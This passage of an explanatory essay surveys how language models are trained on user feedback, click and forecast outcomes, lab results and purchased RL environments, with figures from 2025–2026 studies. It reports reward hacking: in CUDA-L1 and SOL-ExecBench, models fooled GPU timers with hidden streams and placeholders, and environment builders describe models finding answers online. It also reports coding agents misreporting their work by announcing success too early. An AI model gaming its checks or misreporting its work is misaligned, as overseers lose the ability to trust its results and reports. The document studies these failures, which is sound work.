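The system then adds the hint to the original prompt and uses the same model to compute the probability of each token in its old answer and of the most likely alternatives. Suppose the token that opens the file had a probability of 0.05 without the hint and has 0.40 with it. The difference in logarithms is ln(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1, which the system caps at 1 to keep training stable. Training then makes that token more likely even without the hint. One sentence from a user can therefore guide every token of an answer, which makes credit assignment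 easier.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated users and counted the sessions until the model met a user's wishes, without being told them, three times in a row. The averages were:

| Method | One model for all three users | A model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes and leaves the weights alone | 14.5 | 15.1 |

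Combining votes and hints clearly beat using either alone, but with a separate model for each user, the combination was no faster than keeping notes. The users' wishes were also simple. The simulated teacher wanted phrases such as "well done!", the teaching assistant wanted longer comments, and the student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, which might not have helped anyone learn mathematics.

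Hints can also reveal too much. Ronak Malde, founder of Trajectory, a company that sells this kind of training, gave an example in a talk covered in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026). A user can't log in, and the hint is that a login token has expired. A model trained with that hint may learn to assume the cause without investigating. Trajectory has another model rewrite the hint as advice to search the logs.

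Malde also reported that training became unstable in models with about 120 billion parameters when tasks involved 50 to 100 tool calls. The models increasingly produced words of hesitation such as "wait" and "but". Malde said that after several fixes, a model of that size did better on a set of long office tasks than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but Malde gave no scores in the talk. Trajectory still updates its models in batches, and Malde said that learning immediately from each interaction was a long way off.

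Shopify, whose software runs online shops, uses its customers' conversations differently. Its agent answers merchants' questions about their own shops, such as which products are running low, by writing and running database queries. Users supply the tasks, and a model judge supplies the rewards:

1. Product experts write a rubric covering completeness, execution, response quality and safety, and grade real conversations with it.
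2. Engineers adjust the judge until it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. They also check that its scores would have predicted the results of past A/B tests.
3. The judge picks out anonymised conversations that went badly.
4. Several leading models criticise each failure, and another model combines their criticisms into one instruction.
5. The system replays the conversation with that instruction added, and the judge grades it again. If it passes, it becomes training data. If it fails, a person corrects it.
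6. A smaller model learns to imitate the repaired conversations, then trains with GRPO on the judge's scores.

The process runs every day. Shopify reports that the smaller model now gives better answers than the leading models it replaced and costs 96 percent less to run. The saving is an estimate based on yearly costs of about $27 million for a leading model and about $1 million for Shopify's own. The claim about quality depends on the judge, which also chose the failures and supplied the rewards. If the judge misses some kind of mistake, that mistake never enters the repair process and doesn't lower the final score. The main protection is to have people grade random samples, which Shopify recommends.

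### What a coding transcript records

A user who leaves a chatbot may have found the answer or given up, and the log looks the same either way. The essay *The Coding Agent Data Deal* (January 2026) argues that coding agents largely remove this ambiguity. A transcript of a coding session contains the request, the files the agent read, the commands it ran, the error messages and the test results. If the user keeps working on the project, their later messages show what worked and what didn't. Where data policies allow the company to keep the transcript, the company has a complete attempt at a real task and much of the evidence needed to grade it.

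*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish them. It links each session to the code that the programmer finally committed (saved to the project's history). About 59 percent of the code that agents wrote was committed. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, and in another 45.7 percent they corrected its work, rejected it or reported a failure. By comparison, hearts at Meta appeared on one message in a thousand.

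Code survival is still a doubtful measure of quality. When agents wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, 65 percent of their output survived, compared with 56 percent when people and agents shared the writing. Yet the code from the sessions where agents wrote nearly everything introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Baumann and colleagues note that higher survival may mean better work or less checking. The vulnerabilities suggest that less checking is at least part of the reason, so a reward for survival would favour code that people haven't checked.

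Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that even these transcripts leave out a lot. They searched 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, for cases where a developer objected to what an agent had done. They found 16,118, and could see from the log that someone had resolved the problem in only 9.3 percent of them. When developers delete the agent's code or fix it themselves without saying so, the conversation contains no record of it.

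Identifying the objections automatically was also error-prone. A language model first proposed 29,896 cases, and a second check rejected 46 percent of them. Sometimes the model had labelled behaviour a failure by its own standards, though the developer had never complained. Using the first set of labels as a reward would have trained a system on the model's judgments as well as the users'.

In 22.6 percent of the confirmed cases, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early. This figure includes only the misreports that a developer noticed. When nobody catches a false report, the user appears satisfied, as in the booking experiment.

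### Whether user data has delivered

Liu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for sceptics' claim that user data has always been less useful than expected. They had GPT-4o-mini replace answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint or from the original question alone. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers, using conversations from two sources. Including the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, in three of the four combinations of model and source, but lowered scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. One possible reason is that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows detailed instructions less closely.

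Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the grading is partly at fault. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for the stronger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the weaker one. They selected the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem. A judge that compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint chose the fixed one in 34 percent of the stronger model's cases and 54 percent of the weaker one's.

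This is a good reason to distrust a judge that hasn't seen what the user wanted, and GPT-4 graded both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks. But another model decided whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with people's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, and complaints still helped there. The study also tested only revision, not training. A complaint that is very useful for repairing one answer can do little for the next user. The researchers estimated that only about half of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest reflected personal preferences, such as for a vegan recipe.

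The gains companies have reported from training on users' reactions are mostly in tone, timing and fit with a particular product. Meta's chatbot became more cheerful, Tab learned when not to make a suggestion, and Composer's edits stayed in users' code slightly longer. None of these results shows a model learning to solve problems it couldn't solve before, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did with an answer key. Users may be the wrong source for that, since people often ask for help with things they can't check themselves. Their reactions are more useful for learning what an answer key lacks, such as which tasks people bring and when they would prefer no suggestion.

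## Results measured in the world, 2025 to 2026

Raters, judges and users can all approve work that later fails. A developer can instead wait and measure what happens, such as how many people click on an advertisement, whether a predicted event occurs, or how long a program takes to run. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported training language models on all three kinds of measurement, and several companies set out to train models on the results of laboratory experiments.

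### Judging before and after the result

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to training on what they call "human prejudgement". An expert who rates a health assistant's advice does so before anyone has followed it, so the assistant can't learn strategies that the expert undervalues. They propose "grounded" rewards, which come from an action's consequences. Their examples include a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results and the tensile strength of a new material.

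A grounded reward, meaning one based on the outcome of an action, can still come from a person. A diner's report that a cake tasted good is a result, whereas a cook's opinion of the recipe is a prejudgement. A unit test is closer to a prejudgement because it checks only what its author expected to matter. A strength test on a new alloy, by contrast, will give a low reading even if the alloy cracks for a reason nobody had considered.

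Somebody has to choose what to measure. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network that combines measurements to suit the user's goal and adjusts the combination according to how satisfied the user is. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of training. But this method shares a weakness with user ratings, because people can correct a bad reward only if they notice the harm it does.

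The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees that measurements reveal errors that imitation can't fix, but objects that Silver and Sutton leave out learning from other people through language. The objection has some merit, because a low exam score shows that a lesson failed, but a student can also say which explanation was confusing. Sans's harsher blog post, *Entry #3*, accuses Silver and Sutton of dismissing hard problems. How hard those problems are depends on which outcome is measured, and clicks are among the easiest to collect.

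### Clicks on Facebook advertisements

Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests new wordings for their advertisements. Its first models imitated selected examples. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a new one on clicks:

1. They collected old advertisements for which the advertiser had tried several texts with the same image, title and target audience. Each version had at least 2,000 views.
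2. They paired the versions and marked the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, as preferred. This gave about 7 million pairs.
3. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model to predict the preferred text.
4. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against the reward model, with penalties for long texts and for moving too far from the starting policy.

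The reward model picked the right text in only about 57 percent of new pairs. But click counts are noisy. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0 and 3.2 percent and get 2,000 views each, the better text will have the higher measured rate only about 64 percent of the time, so even a perfect predictor would often seem wrong. Millions of pairs average out much of this noise.

Using a reward model also brought back overoptimization. With too much training, predicted scores rose but the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to help choose which version of the policy to keep.

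A ten-week A/B test then compared the new model with an imitation model among 34,849 advertisers in the United States, from February to April 2024. The new model's click-through rate was 6.7 percent higher, at roughly 3.3 percent of views instead of 3.1 percent (p = 0.03). The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase, calculated from the standard error, is about 0.7 to 13 percent, so the test is better evidence that the model helped than of how much it helped.

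Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5 percent more versions of their advertisements. Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from having more versions to choose from rather than from better writing.

### How many views a small gain needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of views that each version needs in an A/B test:

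n = 16p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the usual click rate and δ is the difference to detect. The measured difference between two click rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or about 15.7, which is rounded to 16 in the rule.

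A 6.7 percent gain on a 3 percent click rate is a difference of 0.00201, so

n = 16 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.00201² ≈ 115,000

The test needs that many views for each of the two versions, so a shop whose advertisements get 1,000 views a day would need more than seven months. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of views needed. Detecting a 1 percent gain would take about 5.2 million views per version, while a 50 percent gain would take only about 2,100. A small developer can therefore detect large improvements, but not the small ones that remain once a product works well.

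The formula also assumes that views are independent, but views of one advertiser's products tend to have similar click rates. This similarity is partly why Meta's result was still uncertain after a test with tens of thousands of advertisers.

Most advertisers care more about sales than clicks, but Jiang and colleagues found purchases too rare and noisy to use as feedback. If one view in 1,000 leads to a purchase, detecting a 6.7 percent increase in that rate takes about 3.6 million views per version of the ad. Clicks are a practical proxy, but an exaggerated claim could attract clicks from people who then buy nothing.

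### Forecasts of real events

Forecasts are easier to grade than advertisements in one respect. A forecast usually doesn't affect the event it predicts, so researchers can grade any number of forecasts against one known outcome. With an old advertisement, they know only how people reacted to that text, not how people would have reacted to another.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model saw headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability p. Its reward was

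R = −(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q, so the model does best by reporting the true chance. For an event with a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, 0.5 scores 0.25, and certainty that the event will happen scores 0.30. No forecaster can remove the q(1 − q) part, which is luck, so a single outcome is a noisy reward.

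Standard GRPO distorts this reward when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance, and half the attempts forecast 0 and half forecast 0.1. The forecast of 0 scores 0.01 higher if the event doesn't happen, and the forecast of 0.1 scores 0.19 higher if it does. On average 0.1 scores higher, because 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. After the division, however, whichever forecast scores higher gets +1 and the other gets −1, regardless of the size of the gap. Training therefore favours the forecast of 0, which scores higher nine times out of ten.

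In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, 39.3 percent of the forecasts from standard GRPO were at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 100 percent. Without the division by the standard deviation of rewards, 7.9 percent were that extreme. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the general effect of this division for large groups. Training aims at a distorted target, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the target for the event with a 10 percent probability falls to about 0.6 percent.

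Turtel and colleagues' best forecaster avoided the division, trained on another 100,000 machine-written questions and combined seven forecasts. They tested it on 1,265 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

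The best model trained only on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199, so most of the lead over o1 came from the extra questions and combining forecasts. The market was far more accurate than any of the models.

Later work improved the method. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27 percent and halved its calibration error, the gap between its probabilities and the actual frequencies of events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that the Brier score alone gives a model little reward for guessing on hard open-ended questions, where its confidence should be low. Adding a reward for correct answers made the model more accurate, and it answered "Unknown" only about 4 percent of the time.

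Ye and colleagues also trained the model to search for evidence. It forecast each event on several dates, using only news published by then, so 1,028 events gave 3,965 tasks. The score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on events with two or more possible outcomes, where equal probabilities for every outcome would have scored 0.771. (This version of the score adds up the errors for all outcomes, so the numbers aren't comparable with those in the table.)

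In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) report that a small model trained to search scored 0.254 on 265 forecasting questions, at about 5 percent of the cost of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. The difference in scores is too small to show which model forecasts better. If they calculated the score as Turtel and colleagues did, both models did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent.

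### Running time as a reward

Programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, have to be fast as well as correct. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for speed on KernelBench, a set of 250 GPU programming tasks. The reward was a reference program's running time divided by that of the model's program, so a program that took half as long earned a reward of 2.

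The first measurement, which showed the programs running 18 times faster on average, was wrong. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time, but KernelBench timed only the main one. The model had learned to move work to other streams, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. It did this in 82 of its 250 programs.

Some programs returned a placeholder and calculated the answer only when the checker read it, after timing had ended. Others made the problem smaller or reused stored answers. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream, added checks for placeholders, and used another model to inspect any program whose reward jumped. They also capped the rewards so no single program could dominate training.

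Even without cheating, timings varied from run to run. Li and colleagues therefore tested each program for 30 minutes on its own GPU, alternating with the reference program in random order. Testing a group of eight attempts this way takes four hours of GPU time. *CUDA Agent* (2026) instead gave fixed rewards for reaching certain speeds. Rewarding the raw ratio of running times produced about as many correct programs, but those programs ran slower.

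With the timer fixed, Li and colleagues used the measured speeds both as rewards and as information. The prompt included earlier programs with their speeds, so that the model could compare them. They also tried each use separately:

| Use of the measured speeds | Average speedup | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt only (DeepSeek-R1, no further training) | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| As a reward only | 2.41 | 1.33 |
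| Both | 3.12 | 1.42 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the model in the last two rows had already received other training in GPU programming. The averages also depend heavily on a few large gains. In one task, the reference program multiplied a diagonal matrix as if all its entries were nonzero, and the model made the program 64 times faster by skipping the multiplications by zero.

Other groups have had the same problem with timers. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents that hid work on other streams, reused results between runs and bypassed the timer. A program can make a timer stop too early, even though timing doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

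### Laboratory results

In the best-documented laboratory projects with large language models, experimental results go into the model's prompt, and the model uses them to plan the next experiment. In a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and a robotic laboratory tested them and sent back the measurements. Over six rounds in six months, the project tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein from $698 to $422 per gram, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, adds that GPT-5 also had internet access and a paper on the best existing method. Neither account describes any change to the model's weights.

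R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes a project with the chemistry company Molecule.one. GPT-5.4 proposed a way to improve a reaction used in drug research, and an automated laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 percent. People approved the experiments and corrected some of the procedures.

Researchers have used laboratory results to train protein models, which generate sequences of amino acids instead of words. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* describes preference training like that used for chatbots, but with measured stability in place of human choices. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* describes a cycle in which a model proposes proteins, researchers rank them by experiment, and the model trains on the rankings before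 the next round.

Periodic Labs, a start-up, hopes to use large language models to discover a high-temperature superconductor. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, the company plans to follow the method used to train ChatGPT, but with experiments in place of the reward model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* describes a similar plan at Radical AI, which develops new alloys.

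Training on results measured in the world was still mostly a plan in 2026. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, slides for a conference workshop, Agarwal (2026) wrote that Periodic Labs was starting with a task that is easier to check, identifying the crystal structures in a sample from measurements such as X-ray patterns. Agarwal listed laboratories as reward functions under "What's next?" and warned about how long they take to return a result.

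### Delay, confounding and harm

The Ginkgo laboratory tested about 6,000 mixtures per round, close to the 8,192 attempts that *DAPO* grades per round. But each laboratory round took about a month. At one step a month, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would take more than 860 years. A model trained on laboratory results therefore has to learn much more from each round, or use results from much older versions of the policy. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a biomedical test often answers only part of a question.

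Delay also affects which tasks developers choose. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models to forecast events due to be settled the next day. It stores the forecasts at 8 p.m., looks up the results 24.5 hours later, then assigns the rewards and updates the model. Three models improved over successive rounds on short-term questions such as the next day's highest temperature in Dallas, but this training gives a model no practice at forecasting events that take years.

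*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) explains that using market prices instead of event outcomes as the reward reduces random error but can introduce bias. If an event has a 70 percent chance, the outcome will be 0 or 1, with a mean squared error of 0.21 as an estimate of that chance. A market price of 65 percent has a squared error of only 0.0025 and is available without waiting for the outcome. But a model trained to match the market will also learn the market's mistakes, which is the limit that Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid.

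*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) also replaces a measured result with a model's prediction. Testing a proposed improvement to a language model requires training one, so another model predicts the result from records of earlier experiments, and that prediction is the reward. Predicting takes much less compute than training, but the reward is only as accurate as the prediction.

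Using archives of past results avoids the wait but introduces confounding, in which something else affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose a strong drug cures 50 percent of severe cases and 90 percent of mild ones, while a weaker drug cures 40 and 80 percent. Doctors give the strong drug to 80 severe and 20 mild patients, and 58 of the 100 recover. They give the weaker drug to 20 severe and 80 mild patients, and 72 recover. A model trained on these totals would learn to recommend the weaker drug, even though the strong one works better in both groups.

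Meta reduced this problem by comparing ad texts with the same image and audience, and its A/B test assigned models to advertisers at random. Some outcomes would also have happened anyway. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) uses archived recordings of how xenobots (small moving structures made of frog cells) behaved after electrical pulses of different lengths. Before any training, the researchers had to separate behaviour that depended on the pulse from behaviour that was equally common without it.

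Randomized trials can also harm people when the actions being tested are risky. Suppose a health assistant's new advice raises the rate of a serious complication from 1 to 1.5 percent. By the formula above, detecting the difference takes about 6,300 patients in each group, and by then the new advice will have caused about 32 extra complications. Silver and Sutton note that new drugs will still need slow trials in the real world, and suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

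### Output and value

An accurate measurement can still be a poor guide to value. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40 percent. The total gain was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

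The gains were much smaller at later stages of software development. MIT Sloan reports that developers using AI started 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. If commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, there were more than twice as many commits per release as before. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no increase in total use. Total use could still rise, since new apps may need time to find users.

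Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still have to do before a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. In a standard production formula with that elasticity and equal weights for the two, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 raises output by 24 percent, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 percent.

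This wasn't a training experiment, but it shows how much a reward depends on what is measured. The same tools would have looked far more successful under a reward for commits than under one for releases, and a reward for total use would have shown no improvement. Rewarding outcomes closer to real value, such as releases and new users, also makes training harder, because they are rarer than commits, arrive later, and depend on many decisions besides the code.

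## The market for training tasks and expert graders, 2023 to 2026

Measured outcomes arrive slowly, and most professional work has no answer key or test suite, so AI developers pay other companies for feedback on it. In 2023 they mainly bought people's judgments about which answer they preferred. By 2026 they were also buying simulated workplaces, with tasks for a model to do and graders to score the results.

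### From ranking answers to building workplaces

Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody says the modern data market began in 2020, when vendors hired crowds of low-skilled workers to write sample answers or pick the better of two responses. Around 2024 demand shifted to software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers, who wrote rubrics for agents that search the web. In 2025 vendors added copies of office software for models to practise in.

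Scale AI, founded in 2016, made the same move. It first used contractors to label text and images, and later added better-paid ones with doctorates or nursing degrees (Metz (2025), *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). In February 2026 Chetan Rane, who manages Scale's products for reinforcement learning, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months before (Kantrowitz (2026), *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Rane's figures cover only Scale, but other vendors that used to sell mostly human labels, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, now sell environments too.

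The market still uses cheap labour. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that in November 2025 Mercor ended a project that paid thousands of workers $21 an hour and offered them places on another at $16. Experts can be rushed too. A communications specialist told Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that a client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that workers who ran over went unpaid. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only minutes to check each answer and accepted many wrong ones, so cutting the time for grading can introduce errors into the reward.

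Mercor, one of the largest vendors, was founded in 2023 and took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. Developers of large models supplied 91 percent of that revenue, and Mercor paid about two thirds of it to contractors (周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*). In January 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the yearly revenue of Surge, another large vendor, at close to $1 billion. In the same report, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 start-ups that sell environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Mechanize, for example, concentrates on software engineering tasks, while Turing, a much older company, builds copies of websites.

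### What a developer buys

An environment consists of the software a model can act on and the situation it finds there. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. Foody describes how Mercor builds one for legal work:

1. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real project, and outline the emails, messages and files that such a project would produce. AI models help to write the documents.
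2. Engineers load the documents into working copies of office programs.
3. The lawyers write tasks, such as comparing the most that two oil companies could owe under a particular law, and a rubric for each.
4. The model that the customer wants to improve attempts a task ten times. Software and human reviewers check that the scores match the quality of the attempts.

Coding environments take less work to build, because a vendor can buy a company's private repository and turn each past bug fix into a task. An environment built this way often supports only one task, while a copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds.

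Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. For example, a model may search the web for the solution, or find the fix in a later version of the repository that someone forgot to remove. A vendor usually has to revise a grader many times before such tricks stop working.

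Difficulty matters too, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with a 2 percent pass rate meets the first requirement, but the model will fail all 64 attempts 27 percent of the time (0.98⁶⁴), so a sound task can look impossible. Vendors can check that a task is solvable by having a second expert solve it without seeing the answer.

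### Prices

By June 2025, a single expert annotation could cost up to $100, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Training tasks and environments cost far more.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a product such as Slack, an office messaging program | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
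| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital |
| A vendor's contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |

Labour explains much of the price of a task. In Foody's example, a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500 before the vendor adds a margin. An expensive copy of a program can still be cheap per task, since a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks costs $1,000 per task.

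Foody also mentions developers that buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such customer would spend $100 million a month, when Mercor's total revenue was running at about $167 million a month. Most tasks in such large orders therefore probably cost less than $2,000.

Exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as a shared licence, according to two founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed separately. Reselling a finished task costs almost nothing, so a vendor earns about as much from one exclusive sale as from four or five shared licences. If only two developers are likely to want the task, the vendor earns much more from an exclusive sale.

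*Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) put each leading developer's spending on annotation at roughly $1 billion a year. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over a year on environments alone. Computing still costs far more. One projection put OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $19 billion for 2026.

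### What a defective task wastes

A widely repeated estimate holds that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. It comes from Mechanize's founders, in Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

They then assume that a developer uses each task in five training runs, which brings the computing cost to $2,400 per task. If a defective task costs $200, the developer loses $2,600 in total, 92 percent of it on computing.

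The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens when Erdil and colleagues wrote, which would bring the total to $480. They attribute the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but R1-Zero trained with 16, which would give $600 with the other assumptions unchanged. Mechanize sells carefully made tasks, so it gains if developers accept the argument.

To see when the argument holds, compare a $200 task that has a 30 percent chance of being defective with a $1,000 task that has a 5 percent chance. The prices are realistic, but the defect rates are invented. The cost per sound task is a task's price plus its computing cost, divided by the share of tasks that are sound.

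| Assumption about computing | Cost per sound $200 task | Cost per sound $1,000 task |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 per task | $3,714 | $3,579 |
| $600 per task | $1,143 | $1,684 |
| $2,400 per task, but the developer drops defective tasks after the first of five runs | $2,891 | $3,478 |

The careful task is the better buy only in the first row, and by a small margin. With these defect rates, computing has to cost more than $2,040 per task for that to be true. A task whose tests reject every correct answer is also easy to spot, because all the attempts fail, and dropping it after one run saves most of the computing cost.

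The calculation leaves out the worst defects, which are graders that accept shortcuts. Such a grader still gives a healthy-looking mixture of passes and failures, so the developer keeps using it while the model learns the shortcut. The damage then extends beyond that task and can ruin the whole run, which is a better reason to pay for careful work than wasted computing is. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) quotes Auriel Wright, a former reinforcement learning researcher at Google, as saying that researchers don't want broken environments because "they will make our models worse".

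Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts were fairly easy to find, and that the main bottleneck was managing them and checking their work. Vendors have to keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't using a language model to do the job. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by how many tasks it could make at the required quality.

Good tasks can produce large gains with little computing. Mercor used 1,800 of its tasks and about $500,000 of computing to train GLM 4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 percent. The computing came to about $280 per task, far below Mechanize's estimate. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing. Mercor made both the training tasks and the test, but Foody says the model also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's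 test of professional work.

### Meta's stake in Scale

A developer that orders tasks reveals a good deal about its plans to the vendor. An order for thousands of tax returns suggests that the developer's model is bad at tax and that the developer intends to fix this. According to Reuters, customers also often gave Scale proprietary data and unreleased products for its contractors to work on. The arrangement depended on Scale keeping these secrets from the customers' rivals.

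In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million there in 2024, out of Scale's revenue of $870 million, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Reuters reported that within days of the deal Google was preparing to leave, Microsoft was pulling back, and Elon Musk's xAI was also looking to leave.

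Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes (NBC Los Angeles, *Scale AI not ‘winding down' following Meta deal*). Scale's interim chief executive insisted that the company was independent and that "nothing has changed" in how it protected customers' data (Droege, *A Message from Scale’s Interim CEO, Jason Droege*). But customers can't easily check this, and Meta could get information from Scale without having a vote. Wang was still chairman of Scale's board in July 2026 (Scale AI press release, 2026).

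The deal was only one reason customers left. OpenAI said it had been reducing its work with Scale for six to twelve months because it needed more specialised data, and Google had been looking for other suppliers for over a year. The deal seems to have turned a gradual move into a sudden one. Handshake, a competitor, said its demand "tripled overnight". The break was also incomplete, since in February 2026 Kantrowitz still listed Google DeepMind among the companies Scale helped.

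Scale cut 14 percent of its staff about a month after the deal. In 2026 it laid off dozens more from the team that serves AI developers, though contracts with other businesses and governments were expected to help lift its revenue above $1 billion for the year (Mint's *Scale AI layoffs*).

An independent vendor can leak secrets too. On 30 March 2026, a hacking group said it had stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly out of concern that the theft had exposed how developers train their models. Outsiders don't know how much of the stolen data was training tasks and how much was other material, such as recorded job interviews.

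### Sales to Chinese developers

American vendors also sell to Chinese companies. In November 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, put these sales at roughly half a billion dollars and named nine vendors. The figure comes from an August investigation by Forbes, in which two data entrepreneurs said executives at Tencent and ByteDance had given them the estimate. It is for yearly spending by China's six largest AI developers and covers data labelling of every kind. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

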